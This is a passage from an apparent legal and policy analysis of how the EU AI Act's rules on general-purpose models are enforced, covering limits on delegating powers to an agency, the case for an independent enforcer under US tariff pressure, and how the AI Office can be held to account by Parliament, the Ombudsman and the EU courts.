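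Agencies can also have a lot of influence without binding powers. ESMA and its sister authorities draft technical standards that the Commission adopts, and companies tend to follow agencies' guidelines because they have to justify departing from them. An AI agency that only published guidelines on testing models might well change how companies test them.

### Which of the Commission's powers could an agency hold?

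Taken together, the judgments allow an agency to hold a power if the law defines it precisely and ties it to objective criteria, and if a court can check how the agency used it. No court has applied this test to the AI Act, so the answers in the table are predictions.

| Power | Main limits in the Act | Could an agency hold it? |
|---|---|---|
| Requesting documents | The documents must be ones the provider has to keep, or ones needed for a stated purpose | Almost certainly |
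| Testing a model | The provider's information is insufficient, or there are systemic risks to investigate | Probably |
| Designating a model as posing systemic risk | The 10^25 threshold, or the criteria in Annex XIII | Probably above the threshold; less certain below it |
| Judging whether a company has reduced a risk enough | No general standard for how much risk is acceptable | Probably only the technical part |
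| Ordering a model's withdrawal | The measure must be "necessary and appropriate" | Probably not as the Act is written |

Requests for documents are the easiest case, because a court can check whether the regulator needed the documents. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) already demands records from credit rating agencies, which it supervises directly.

Testing a model is more intrusive, especially if the tester asks for the model's weights. But testing is a way of gathering evidence, which interferes less with a business than banning it from certain trades, as ESMA may do. A court could check whether the provider's documents were insufficient and whether the tests required so much access. An agency would have some freedom in choosing which models to test first, but every regulator has to set priorities.

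An agency could easily designate a model that has crossed the 10^25 threshold, because it would mostly be checking a calculation. Below the threshold, the decision depends on the criteria in Annex XIII, and the Act does not specify how much weight each one carries. One model might have few users but be very good at finding security flaws, while another has 100 million users and unremarkable abilities. An agency's experts could compare the two models' abilities, but they would have a harder time showing that they had applied the Act, and not their own policy preference, in deciding which model belongs in the stricter class.

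An agency could not change the threshold. The Commission does that through delegated acts, and Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union allows the legislature to give that power only to the Commission. Setting the threshold is also more political than applying it. The November 2023 draft set it at 10^26, ten times the figure in the final Act, and would have given governments a vote on any change.

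The doctrine becomes a serious obstacle when the regulator has to judge whether a company has done enough about a risk. Suppose tests show that a model's safeguards block 98 per cent of attempts to get help with making a dangerous virus. An agency could confirm the figure. But someone has to decide whether the other 2 per cent is acceptable, and whether stricter safeguards are worth it if they also stop vaccine researchers from getting answers. The Act does not set an acceptable level of risk, so this decision involves balancing objectives, a task the Court has reserved for the institutions.

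ESMA also has to weigh a ban's benefits against its harm to the market, as an agency's lawyers could point out, but ESMA's bans are temporary and the law lists the threats that justify them. If Parliament and the Council set required test results for particular dangers, an agency could apply them with much less legal risk. But the two institutions would have to update those requirements often, because the tests and the models change quickly.

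Withdrawing a model from the market is the least suitable power for an agency, because the Act barely limits it and the decision can affect many other companies and even foreign relations. Parliament and the Council could probably give an agency a narrower emergency power modelled on ESMA's. The agency might suspend a model for up to three months if tests found a danger listed in the law and the provider had not fixed it. The Commission would still decide on permanent withdrawal.

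Fines are an easier case than withdrawal. ESMA can fine credit rating agencies, but the legislature has listed the infringements in detail and set a range of fines for each type. The AI Act sets only a maximum fine and some general factors, so an agency would probably need a more detailed scale.

For the most difficult decisions, Parliament and the Council could copy the Banco Popular arrangement, in which an agency prepares the decision and the Commission approves it. The Commission would then have to take real responsibility for the decision, since a veto alone was not enough in *Meroni*. In *Banco Popular*, the General Court accepted an approval that largely referred to the agency's reasons. Simoncini cites Filipe Brito Bastos's objection that such an approval doesn't show whether the Commission used its own judgment.

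The present arrangement has a similar weakness in practice. The College of Commissioners can adopt an AI Act fine without debating it, based on a file that the AI Office prepared, so outsiders may find it just as hard to tell how closely the Commissioners looked at the case. This arrangement causes no problem under *Meroni*, because the Office's staff work for the Commission and the College has not handed its power to another body. Whether an agency would enforce the Act better is a separate question from whether it would be lawful.

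### Do the rules hand political choices to companies and the Commission?

Keeping the Office inside the Commission may not solve the whole legal problem. Andrea Palumbo, a legal scholar at KU Leuven, argues that the systemic risk rules in both the AI Act and the Digital Services Act let the Commission and companies make choices that belong to Parliament and the Council (*Systemic Risk Management and the Constitutional Limits of Delegating Political Discretion*).

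Palumbo begins with the cases on what the legislature must decide itself. Besides *Meroni*, these include judgments on Article 290, under which the Commission may supplement a law but may not settle its "essential elements". In 2012, for example, the Court annulled a Council decision on guarding the EU's sea borders. The decision allowed border guards to stop ships and detain people, and the Court held that only the legislature could authorise such serious interference with fundamental rights. Palumbo concludes from these cases that the legislature must settle controversial questions in which important interests conflict.

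Companies have to guard against systemic risks, which include damage to public health, public security and "society as a whole", but neither law defines these terms precisely. A company first has to decide what they mean for its own product, and the Commission can influence its choices through informal talks and codes of practice. Palumbo considers many of these choices political, because people with different political views would reasonably choose differently and no objective criterion can settle the matter. In a shorter version of the argument, *Delegated Powers, Political Choices* (2025), Palumbo warns that the lack of such criteria makes arbitrary decisions more likely.

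If this is right, the problem would be worse for an independent agency than for the Commission, because the case law gives agencies less discretion. Only a more detailed law would help.

The argument is stronger for online platforms than for AI models. To reduce the risk of disinformation, a platform may remove or hide legal posts, so a company and the Commission end up deciding what other people can say. *Governing platforms through corporate risk management* (Griffin, 2025) likewise criticises the Digital Services Act for relying on vague and contestable values. Palumbo acknowledges that the effect on fundamental rights is less evident under the AI Act, but points out that many people now use language models to find information, as they do search engines. A model that refuses to discuss a subject can therefore restrict what millions of people learn about it.

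A company may not be exercising delegated public power at all when it makes its own product safer. The bodies in *Meroni* set levies that other companies had to pay. An AI developer that adds a safeguard is complying with a legal duty, as a car maker does when it decides how to make its brakes safe. Palumbo would answer that the developer's choices also affect third parties. But so do many safety decisions, and few people think that Parliament must make all of them.

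The strongest reply is that technical fields need open-ended rules, and that the courts have accepted them. A law that listed every dangerous ability of AI models in 2024 would already be out of date. In *Poland v Parliament and Council* (2022), the Court of Justice reviewed a rule that requires platforms to make "best efforts" to keep unlicensed copyright works off their sites. Poland argued that the rule endangered freedom of expression because platforms would block lawful uploads as a precaution. The Court upheld the rule, holding that a law may use open wording to keep pace with changing circumstances and may let companies choose the measures that suit them best.

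The short-selling judgment supports the same reply. The Court let an agency, ESMA, act to protect "financial stability", even though the term is imprecise and people disagree about when markets are in danger. The Commission is in a stronger position than ESMA because the treaties themselves establish it and make it responsible for applying EU law.

Palumbo accepts that open wording is common in EU law but thinks that "systemic risk" is more open than usual. No law defines a healthy society in the way that copyright law defines infringement. The legislature also attached limits to the copyright rule, including a ban on blocking lawful uploads, and the Court relied on them. The AI Act contains much less about what companies must not do when they reduce a risk.

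Still, the AI Act gives companies and the Commission less freedom than the phrase "society as a whole" suggests, because it covers only risks specific to the most advanced models. *It will be what we want it to be* (Correia de Carvalho, 2025) examines how EU law tries to limit companies' discretion over such risks. The AI Act does this partly by letting the Commission test a model rather than accept the company's own assessment.

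The Court will therefore probably uphold the system as a whole, although it has never ruled on political discretion in this kind of risk regulation. Individual decisions may be more vulnerable. The code of practice for general-purpose models lists four main risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Hardly anyone disputes that a model should not help attackers shut down a power grid, so in a case about cyberattacks the Commission would mostly have to prove technical facts. But people disagree about when political persuasion becomes harmful manipulation. A company fined for doing too little about manipulation could therefore make much better use of Palumbo's argument than one fined for leaving its model's weights unprotected.

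## Would an independent agency enforce the rules better?

An independent agency could probably resist political pressure better than the AI Office can. But there is little evidence so far that pressure has distorted the enforcement of EU digital law. An agency would also take years to set up and need the same scarce specialists as the AI Office. In *The case for a European Union digital enforcement authority* (2026), a policy brief for the think tank Bruegel, Mario Mariniello recommends an agency for the Digital Services Act (DSA) but considers it too early for one under the AI Act.

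### One institution with several jobs

The College of Commissioners would have to agree to a fine against OpenAI, but it also oversees trade talks with the United States, proposes new laws and promotes European AI. A fine could lead to US tariffs on European exports, so the College might be reluctant to agree to one. Mariniello also sees the opposite danger, that the Commission might try to help European companies by treating foreign ones too harshly.

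Like the AI Act, the DSA has stricter independence rules for national regulators than for the Commission. It requires national regulators to act with "complete independence" but requires nothing similar of the Commission, as Verfassungsblog (2025) points out. The treaties do oblige the Commission to be independent, but they also give it other jobs.

The US has repeatedly pressed the EU to change its digital policy. According to Bruegel, the Commission suspended work on a digital levy in 2021 after the US threatened tariffs. In 2024 it dropped rules meant to protect European cloud data from foreign courts, after the US threatened to exclude European companies from government contracts. In November 2025 the US demanded concessions on digital rules in return for lower steel tariffs, and Commission Vice-President Teresa Ribera accused it of blackmail.

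However, the levy and the cloud rules were still proposals. An agency would not have prevented either retreat, because the Commission would still have been responsible for proposing them.

Members of the Commission have reportedly intervened to delay penalties against Google. Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU needs European digital agency to close enforcement gap, experts say*, cites 2025 media reports that Trade Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič had lobbied to delay an antitrust sanction because he feared for the trade truce with Washington. Zenner and Koomen (2026), in *Closing the EU Enforcement Gap*, write that in early 2026 Commission President Ursula von der Leyen personally delayed a fine over Google Search that the competition department had already prepared.

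The Commission eventually fined Google over its search engine. Euronews' *Brussels slaps €890m fine on Google despite looming new US tariffs* (2026) reports that the Commission imposed the fine in July under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), the EU's competition rules for the largest platforms, and that it also covered restrictions on app developers. If the earlier reports are right, pressure delayed the decision but did not prevent it.

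Mariniello found no evidence, as of March 2026, that the Commission had wrongly enforced the DMA, the DSA or the AI Act. But outsiders rarely know enough to prove that the Commission should have opened a case and didn't.

Küsters, in *Making Enforcement Negotiable?*, looked for signs of such inaction by counting official documents about the DMA. After Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, the monthly number of documents rose 18 per cent, but formal enforcement decisions fell 37 per cent. Küsters considers this consistent with political influence but not proof of it.

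The fall looks less dramatic in absolute numbers, since the monthly rates correspond to about 14 decisions in the 10.5 months before the inauguration and about 14 in the 16.5 months after it. The first period also began in March 2024, when the Commission opened five investigations at once, and both DMA fines in the data came in the second period.

### What studies of other regulators have found

Mariniello's case for independence therefore relies on evidence from other fields. He cites Lambert (2019), who found that American bank regulators were 44.7 per cent less likely to start enforcement action against banks that lobbied them. This shows that influence can distort enforcement, but not that independence prevents this, since some American bank regulators, including the Federal Reserve, are independent agencies.

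Koop and Hanretty (2018) studied competition authorities in 30 OECD countries and found that the formally more independent ones had a better reputation for the quality of their work, as did larger ones. Koop and Jordana (2022) surveyed the literature and found that most studies of utility and financial regulation reported either a clear benefit from independence or no significant effect. Ma (2010) found that independence improved competition enforcement, but that the benefit disappeared if the government kept some control in practice.

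These studies suggest that real independence often helps, and that an enforcer's size matters too. They don't justify a conclusion as strong as Mariniello's, that delegating enforcement to an agency would "greatly improve" its quality. The AI Office's enforcement teams are small, so it might gain as much from more staff as from independence.

### The tariff game

Mariniello uses a simple game to explain how an agency could help against foreign pressure. The EU chooses whether to enforce its rules against an American company, and the US chooses whether to impose a tariff. The EU gains B from enforcement, and the US loses L. In a trade war, the EU loses D(EU) and the US loses D(US). Mariniello assumes B is larger than L and D(EU) is larger than B, so the EU loses more from a trade war than it gains by enforcing.

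The table gives the EU result first and the US result second. The numbers are invented, with B = 4, L = 2, D(EU) = 10 and D(US) = 3.

| | US imposes a tariff | US imposes no tariff |
|---|---|---|
| EU enforces | B − D(EU), −L − D(US): **−6, −5** | B, −L: **4, −2** |
| EU does not enforce | −D(EU), −D(US): **−10, −3** | 0, 0: **0, 0** |

If neither side can commit in advance, the EU enforces the rules, because doing so raises its payoff by 4 whatever the US does. The US imposes no tariff, because a tariff lowers its payoff by 3 whether or not the EU enforces the rules.

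The result changes if the US credibly commits to punishing enforcement. The EU then gets −6 if it enforces and 0 if it doesn't, so it gives way. Mariniello describes enforcement followed by a tariff as a second possible equilibrium, but on his own assumptions the EU would do better by not enforcing. He still expects the two sides to end up with neither enforcement nor a tariff.

If an independent agency enforced the rules and the Commission could not stop it, the bottom row of the table would disappear. The US would get −5 with a tariff and −2 without one, so it would do better without. Mariniello expects Washington to give up retaliating eventually, because it would be hurting itself without changing anything.

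### Where the argument is fragile

The last step works only if the US abandons the commitment that made its threat credible. If the US keeps punishing enforcement even though this also hurts the US, the EU gets −6 instead of the 0 it could have had by giving way, so the agency would have made the EU worse off. The US might well accept its own losses for years if it also wanted to deter other countries from fining American companies.

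The US government may not see a tariff as a loss, because tariffs bring in revenue and please some domestic industries. If it values these benefits more than avoiding a trade war, it will impose the tariff whatever the EU does. The EU should then enforce the rules, since −6 is better than −10, but the Commission could reach that conclusion without an independent agency.

The EU could still give way to foreign pressure if it had an independent agency. Parliament and the Council could weaken the law or cut the agency's budget in return for lower tariffs. That would be slower and more public than quietly delaying a fine, so an agency would still offer some protection. But its leaders would have to choose which cases to open, and foreign governments could put pressure on them personally. In August 2025 Trump threatened sanctions against EU officials who enforce the DSA, according to Bruegel's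 *It is time for an independent European Digital Authority* (2025).

The Google fine shows that the Commission can enforce the rules under threat without an independent agency, but also that the threats can continue afterwards. *Google fine 'creates uncertainty' for EU-US trade deal, USTR says* (Euronews, 2026) reports that Washington considered the trade deal in jeopardy. *Trump says the US will investigate EU trade practices* (Superville and Binkley, 2026) reports that, the day after the fine, Trump announced an investigation into EU trade practices and predicted "a substantial TARIFF".

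An agency's fine would probably have provoked the same reaction, since Trump was objecting to what American companies have to pay. Mariniello himself notes that in January 2026 the US State Department threatened Britain over an investigation of X by Ofcom, the media regulator, even though the government has no control over Ofcom's investigations. He considers such threats empty in the long run, but European exporters could still suffer in the meantime.

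### Why Mariniello would wait with the AI Act

Mariniello sees the DSA as the best candidate for enforcement by an independent agency. It attracts the most political pressure because it affects free speech, and he does not expect its obligations to change soon. The Commission's guidelines also increasingly limit the enforcer's discretion.

For the AI Act, he sees a fairly low risk of conflict with the *Meroni* limits on delegation because much of the Act works like product regulation, but he acknowledges that the duty to reduce systemic risks gives the enforcer more discretion.

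Mariniello's main objection to an independent agency is that the law is still changing. Legislators added the rules for general-purpose models in a hurry after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Three years later, before all of the Act applied, the Commission proposed amending it. The AI Office helps draft such proposals, and Mariniello thinks their quality could fall significantly if its specialists moved to an agency. The agency could still offer advice, but he warns that separate enforcers may lose influence over new laws.

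The first enforcement cases support his argument. They have revealed a dispute over whether the Act covers models still in testing, and the AI Office's staff are well placed to suggest a clearer rule.

Zenner and Koomen want an agency sooner. They propose setting up a Digital Enforcement Agency during the EU's 2028–2034 budget period to cover the AI Act, the DSA, the DMA and some cross-border data cases. By then, they argue, the relevant parts of the AI Act will have been in force for two years. That would give the agency some experience to build on, but it would not make the technology easier to predict.

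### ESMA and AMLA as models

Both proposals borrow from ESMA, the EU's financial markets agency, and from the newer Anti-Money Laundering Authority (AMLA). AMLA was set up in June 2024 and will supervise 40 large cross-border financial groups. Like ESMA, it can investigate and fine companies, and they can challenge its decisions in the EU courts.

| | ESMA | AMLA | AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides on fines? | The heads of the national regulators, on the Board of Supervisors | An Executive Board with a chair and five independent full-time members | The College of Commissioners |
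| Who appoints the leaders? | The Board of Supervisors, with Parliament's approval | The Council; it appoints the chair after Parliament has examined the Commission's candidates | The Commission |
| What protects them from dismissal? | Five-year terms; removal only for serious misconduct or if they no longer meet the conditions for the job | The chair has the same protection against removal | The AI Act provides no special protection |
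| Do supervised companies pay fees? | Yes, in proportion to the expected cost of supervision | Yes, based on size and risk | No |

Under ESMA's model, national regulators would vote on fines against AI companies, which would give them far more power than the AI Board has. AMLA's model would give governments a say in choosing the agency's board but not in individual cases, so it seems better suited to keeping trade disputes out of enforcement.

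But AMLA has hardly any record yet. According to Bruegel, it should be fully operational in 2028, about four years after its creation. Its creation shows that Parliament and the Council are willing to set up such an agency, but it is too early to tell how well one resists pressure.

### What an agency would cost

Mariniello expects that an agency to enforce the Digital Services Act would take three to four years to set up, and an AI agency would probably take about as long. If the Commission transferred the AI Office's staff in 2028, they might have to move in the middle of cases against OpenAI or Anthropic.

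Zenner and Koomen want 450 to 500 staff for their agency, including 140 for general-purpose models and data processing. About 350 would come from the Commission, but that figure includes posts that are only planned. The agency would therefore depend on hiring that the AI Office is already struggling to do.

One proposal is to save time by converting HaDEA, an existing EU agency that manages health and digital spending programmes, into an independent AI agency. This would provide offices and administrators, but HaDEA cannot enforce laws against companies. Parliament and the Council would still have to pass a founding law and amend the AI Act.

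An agency would also be less politically accountable. If the Commission withdrew a model that thousands of European companies use, Parliament could force all the commissioners to resign, but it could not remove an agency's board just because it disagreed with a decision. This difference matters little when a company has failed to hand over documents, but much more when a decision affects a large part of the economy.

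The Commission could make some improvements without an agency. CERRE's *EU Regulation and Institutions for Digital Competitiveness* (2025) recommends separate teams inside the Commission for law-making, enforcement, evaluation and industrial strategy. Zenner and Koomen note that the members of CERRE, a think tank, include several companies that an agency would regulate. CERRE's proposal would separate the AI Office's supervisors from the staff who promote AI, but it would offer less protection against tariff threats because the College of Commissioners would still decide on fines.

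Zenner and Koomen also want legal deadlines for each stage of a case, modelled on the 12 to 15 months allowed for cross-border data protection cases. Parliament and the Council could impose such deadlines on the Commission too.

### The review due by 2029

The AI Act requires the Commission to return to the question. The European Commission's *Article 112* sets three dates:

- By 2 August 2028, the Commission must evaluate whether the AI Office has enough powers and whether it needs more resources.
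- By 2 August 2029, and every four years after that, it must publish a report that considers the structure of enforcement and the possible need for an EU agency.
- By 2 August 2031, it must assess how the Act has been enforced and, where appropriate, propose changes, which could include an agency.

The Commission will therefore judge whether to give up some of its own power. It must take into account the views of the AI Board, Parliament and the Council, but the Act does not require it to propose an agency even if they all want one.

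The 2029 report may also come too early to settle the matter, because at the pace of the DSA cases, the AI Office will have finished very few cases by then. If the Commission then proposed an agency, and agreeing the law took two years and setting up the agency took four, as with AMLA, it would be fully operational in about 2035.

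## Who can hold the AI Office to account?

If the Commission fines a provider of AI models, the provider can ask the EU courts to cancel the fine. People who think the AI Office is doing too little can rarely bring a court case. They can complain to the European Ombudsman, request documents or try to interest members of the European Parliament, but none of these steps can force the Office to investigate a company.

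Because the Office is legally part of the Commission, these controls apply to the Commission as a whole. Parliament cannot dismiss the head of the AI Office, and nobody can sue the Office separately.

### What Parliament can do

The EU treaties oblige the Commission to answer questions from members of Parliament. If a member asked how many qualified alerts the AI Office had closed, the Commission would have to reply, but it could leave out the details to protect trade secrets. Parliament has no specific penalty for an evasive answer. Still, members learn some facts this way, such as the staff numbers that Virkkunen gave Parliament.

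Parliament also has a group of members who monitor how the Commission carries out the AI Act. Euronews reported in October 2024 that Michael McNamara and Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, would chair it. The group can invite officials and experts but cannot order the Commission to hand over documents. Benifei reported to Parliament's internal market committee in January 2025. Agence Europe's *European Parliament’s monitoring groups note lack of transparency and resources* reports complaints from the groups monitoring the AI Act and the Digital Markets Act. The Commission has since proposed more posts for the Office, though it is unclear whether the criticism influenced the proposal.

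In March 2026 the group heard from the European Data Protection Supervisor, who enforces the Act when EU institutions use AI systems themselves (Wiewiórowski, 2026, *Governance and Enforcement structure of the AI Act*). If the AI Office used such a system to sort complaints, the Supervisor could investigate the system and fine the Commission. But the Supervisor has no say in how the Office treats OpenAI.

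Members can also draw on Parliament's own researchers. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026) found that the Commission's list of national contact points covered only eight of the 27 member states seven months after the deadline for naming them.

Parliament has firmer rights over money. Each year it decides whether to grant the Commission "discharge", which means approving how the Commission spent the EU budget. The Commission must provide the information Parliament needs for this and act on its comments. But the AI Office does not receive a separate discharge, and Parliament is unlikely to refuse the whole Commission discharge because of a few slow investigations. A refusal has no automatic legal effect, although one in 1998 started a crisis that ended with the whole Commission resigning. Parliament's vote on the next budget probably matters more to the Office, since the new posts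 depend on it.

Parliament can also force all the Commissioners out through a motion of censure. This takes two-thirds of the votes cast, and the votes in favour must come from a majority of all members. No motion has ever passed. In July 2025, 175 members voted to censure Ursula von der Leyen's Commission and 360 voted against. Parliament cannot use censure to remove Virkkunen alone, and few members would remove the whole Commission over one AI model.

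### Auditors, the Ombudsman and requests for documents

The European Court of Auditors checks whether EU institutions spend money lawfully and well. It can demand any document it needs from the Commission, but the Commission does not have to follow its recommendations. Its May 2024 report on the EU's AI ambitions covered investment and coordination, and came out before the AI Office had any rules on models to enforce. The auditors could examine the Office's enforcement next, as they did in 2020 for the Commission's work on mergers and antitrust.

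The European Ombudsman investigates maladministration, such as unjustified delays or a failure to give reasons. Any EU citizen or resident can complain without showing that the matter affects them personally. The Ombudsman can inspect the Commission's files, including confidential ones, but can only make recommendations. In November 2025 the Ombudsman found maladministration in how the Commission had prepared several urgent legislative proposals in other fields, including one on companies' sustainability duties, but the proposals still went ahead.

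Outsiders have a more enforceable right when they ask for documents. Under Regulation (EC) No 1049/2001, the Commission normally has 15 working days to answer a request. If it refuses and then confirms the refusal, the applicant can go to the General Court. The *New York Times* did this after the Commission refused its request for von der Leyen's text messages with the head of Pfizer. In May 2025 the court annulled the refusal because the Commission had not plausibly explained why it did not have the messages. The ruling entitled the newspaper to a proper answer, but not to the messages themselves.

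The exceptions to this right are broad. The one for commercial interests has no specific limits, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, and Novelli and colleagues suggest reading it more narrowly for the AI Office. The exception for investigations may be a bigger obstacle. In competition cases, the Court of Justice lets the Commission presume, without checking each document, that releasing its file would do harm. If the Court extended that presumption to the AI Act, a journalist who asked for the Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic would probably get nothing while the cases were open.

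The public has stronger rights to environmental information under the Aarhus Convention, an international treaty. *Complaint accuses EU of hiding data centres' energy and water use* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the journalism organisation Lighthouse Reports has used the convention to challenge EU rules that keep individual data centres' figures secret. Providers must document how much energy their models consume, and the AI Office can ask for that documentation. A citizen might therefore have a better chance of learning how much electricity a model used than why the Office considered it safe.

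### Who can bring a case?

In an *action for annulment*, the applicant asks the EU courts to strike down a binding decision. The applicant normally has two months to bring the action and can argue, for example, that the Commission lacked the power to act, skipped an essential procedural step or misapplied the law. Member states, Parliament and the Council can challenge any binding act. A person or company can challenge a decision addressed to them, but to challenge one addressed to somebody else, they must usually show that it concerns them "directly and individually".

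The second condition is very hard to meet. Under the Court's *Plaumann* judgment of 1963, a decision must affect the applicant because of circumstances that set them apart from everyone else. Serious harm alone is not enough. In 2021 the Court of Justice ruled that families who argued the EU's climate targets were too weak could not challenge them in court, because climate change affects everybody in some way.

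If the Commission fails to act, an applicant can bring an *action for failure to act*, but must first call on the Commission to act and give it two months to respond. If the Commission refuses, it has taken a position, so the applicant normally can't bring this action and has to try to challenge the refusal instead. The action works best when the law requires the Commission to act. In 2015 Sweden won such a case because the Commission had missed a legal deadline for setting criteria for hormone-disrupting chemicals. The AI Act mostly provides that the Commission "may" investigate, so applicants have much less to enforce.

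| Who goes to court? | What do they object to? | Would the court hear the case? | What could they win? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fined provider | The fine | Yes | A lower fine or none |
| A citizens' group | The lack of an investigation | Almost certainly not | Nothing |
| The scientific panel | The closing of its alert | Almost certainly not | Nothing |
| A firm that complained about its model supplier | The closing of proceedings against the supplier | Possibly | A new decision |
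| A member state | The closing of an alert or of proceedings | Only if the closing is a binding act | A new decision |

### The fined provider

In an ordinary annulment case, judges can strike down a decision but cannot write a new one. They have more power over fines, because Article 101 of the Act gives the Court "unlimited jurisdiction", which lets judges replace the Commission's amount with their own. They can also raise a fine but rarely do. In a 2007 cartel case, they slightly increased the fine for the chemical company BASF.

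A provider doesn't have to wait for a fine before going to court. It could probably challenge a decision demanding access to its model, since that decision is binding and annulling it later would not erase what the Commission had learned. It is less clear whether a provider could challenge a request for information. Article 91 calls it a request, but a provider that ignores it risks a fine, so a court might well treat it as binding. The provider could not separately challenge the Commission's preliminary findings, because they only prepare the final decision.

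The deadline for directly challenging the Commission's July 2026 regulation on proceedings passed in mid-October. But a provider challenging an emergency order it received could still argue in court that the regulation on which the order was based was unlawful.

Novelli and colleagues expect designation as a model with systemic risk to become a major subject of litigation, and think rich providers could use lawsuits to delay the stricter duties. They may overestimate the delay, because going to court does not suspend a decision unless a judge orders it, and Amazon's brief success under the Digital Services Act shows that such an order may not last.

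No public source mentions a court case about enforcing the rules on general-purpose models. This is unsurprising, because Stanciuc reports that by early December 2026 the Commission had done no more than send OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information. If it goes further, an obvious ground for a challenge would be the question of whether the Act covers models in testing, which Euronews reports is disputed.

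The most similar pending dispute concerns the Digital Markets Act. According to Tuoi Tre News' *Google challenges EU orders to open up to AI, search-engine rivals* (2026), Google is challenging one order to give AI rivals such as OpenAI access to its services and another to share search data with competitors. Google argues that the orders would weaken privacy safeguards and irreversibly harm European users. An AI developer could make a similar argument against handing over its model's weights.

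### The citizens' group and the closed alert

Suppose a German consumer group finds that a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice and traces the problem to the underlying model. It asks the Commission to test the model, and the Commission does nothing. *EU begins enforcing AI Act* reports that both individuals and businesses can notify the AI Office of suspected violations. But the group lacks the formal right to complain that Article 89 gives to firms that build products on the model. If the group sued, the EU courts would almost certainly reject the case, because the Commission does not have to give the group a decision and the model does not affect the group differently from everyone else.

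The group might do better by suing the developer. The AI Act is on the EU's list of laws that approved consumer organisations can enforce through collective actions in national courts. The developer would answer that only the Commission can enforce the rules on models, and the national court could refer that question to the Court of Justice. Simoncini describes a case in which the Court used such a referral to review non-binding European Banking Authority guidelines that nobody could have asked it to annul directly. The Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models could reach the Court in the same way.

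A firm that uses a model in its own product has a better chance of holding the AI Office to account. One example is the French company whose American supplier never explained the limits of its model. If the Commission has opened proceedings because of the company's complaint, the European Commission's own regulation requires it to hear the company before closing them, and to close them "by a decision". The company could argue that this right sets it apart from everyone else.

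*Alpharma Inc. v. Council of the European Union* (2002), decided by the Court of First Instance (now the General Court), offers some support. The Council had used a general regulation to ban an antibiotic that Alpharma made for animal feed. The court let Alpharma challenge the ban because the ban had cut short an authorisation procedure in which the company had procedural rights. The French company would have a much weaker case if the Commission had never opened proceedings.

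The scientific panel has almost no chance of successfully challenging the AI Office in court. It is not a legal person, so it probably cannot sue in its own name. Its members could sue as individuals, but a decision to close an alert does not change their legal position. They could challenge their own dismissal, which would give them some protection against reprisals. A government could try to challenge the decision to close an alert, but it would have to find out about the alert and then convince the court that closing it had binding effects.

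### How closely do judges check technical decisions?

Judges rarely replace the Commission's view of a complex technical question with their own. They check whether the Commission made an obvious mistake, misused its powers or clearly exceeded its discretion. They can still be strict about how it reached its view.

The Technical University of Munich benefited from this in *Technische Universität München* (1991). It had bought an electron microscope from Japan and wanted to import it without paying duty. The Commission refused after a group of experts advised that a European company made an equivalent microscope. The Court of Justice annulled the refusal because the experts lacked knowledge of the fields in which the university wanted to use the microscope, the university had not had a chance to explain its position, and the Commission had not given adequate reasons. The Court held that such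 procedural guarantees matter even more when an authority has wide discretion.

In *Tetra Laval* (2005) the Court also examined the evidence closely. The Commission had blocked a carton maker from taking over a company that made machines for plastic bottles, because it predicted that the combined firm would use its strength in cartons to win customers for bottles. The Court held that judges must check whether the evidence is accurate, reliable and consistent, whether it includes everything relevant, and whether it supports the conclusion.

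If the Commission ordered a developer to withdraw a model that could hack into water plants, the developer could show that the testers had used an old version of the control software or had ignored tests with the opposite result. It could also ask whether any of the testers understood water plants. But if safeguards stopped 98 per cent of attacks in sound tests, judges would probably let the Commission decide whether that was enough.

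In Alpharma's case, the Court of First Instance likewise accepted that the institutions decide how much risk is unacceptable for society. They may act before scientists have proved a danger, but they need adequate scientific data and cannot rely on conjecture. The court judges a decision by the information the institution had, or should have had, at the time. The Commission would therefore not lose a case merely because a test published a year later showed the model was safe.

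A provider that has been fined can expect the closest court review. In a 2011 case about a copper-tube cartel, the Court of Justice held that judges cannot cite the Commission's discretion as a reason not to examine the law and the facts in depth. A company fined for poor risk assessment therefore has a better chance of getting a court to re-examine the technical issues than its critics have of getting a court to consider them at all.

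### Must the Commission answer its scientists?

*Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002), decided on the same day as *Alpharma*, concerned another antibiotic in the same ban. Pfizer was the world's only producer of virginiamycin, which farmers added to feed to make animals grow faster, according to *Precautionary Principle*, an article in the *German Law Journal*. Denmark feared that the drug would make bacteria resistant to medicines people need. The EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition advised that virginiamycin posed no immediate risk to public health in Denmark, but the Council banned it.

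The court held that the Council could depart from the advice, because scientists have no democratic mandate and public authorities bear the political responsibility. But an institution that departs from a scientific opinion must give reasons of at least the same scientific standard as the opinion. The Council met this standard by using parts of the committee's analysis and reports from other scientific bodies. UNEP, the UN's environment programme, notes that the court rejected all of Pfizer's claims.

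This rule might apply to a qualified alert. If 31 experts warn, with reasons, that a model endangers water plants, the AI Office would presumably need equally good scientific reasons to close the alert. The panel also seems to have the qualities that the *Alpharma* judgment requires of scientific advisers, including excellence and independence.

But the comparison has two weaknesses. The committee in *Pfizer* had assessed the risk, whereas the panel needs only a reason to suspect one to send an alert. The Office might also accept everything in the alert and still close it because the provider has already fixed the problem or another model is more urgent, and which case deserves the Office's time isn't a purely scientific question. *Pfizer* fits best if the Office closes an alert because it thinks the panel got the science wrong.

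Even then, somebody would have to enforce the rule. Pfizer and Alpharma were able to go to court because the bans had cut short authorisation procedures in which they had procedural rights. Nobody loses a comparable right when the Office closes an alert. A panel member could more realistically complain to the Ombudsman, who could inspect the file and use *Pfizer* as a standard of good administration, though the Commission could still ignore the Ombudsman's recommendation.

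Providers can use the rule much more easily. If the panel advised that a model was safe and the Commission still withdrew it, the provider could demand reasons of the same scientific standard as the panel's advice. It could also complain if the Commission had not asked the panel. The AI Act doesn't require that consultation, but in *Alpharma* the court held that institutions facing very complex scientific facts may act without consulting the EU's scientific committee only in exceptional circumstances. The Commission could answer that its model testers had provided the scientific evidence.

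### Should outsiders have stronger remedies?

The AI Office can lose publicly in court if it imposes a poorly justified fine, but if it never opens a case, its inaction will probably not come before a judge. The law therefore gives the Office very little reason to worry about failing to act, which over time could make it too cautious, even without improper pressure.

Defenders of the arrangement can reply that political bodies exist to push the Commission to act. If any campaign group could sue to demand an investigation, the groups with the best lawyers would decide which models the Office's small staff tested. Companies could also use such cases to harass their competitors. Parliament can weigh an AI danger against other demands on public money, which a court hearing one case cannot do.

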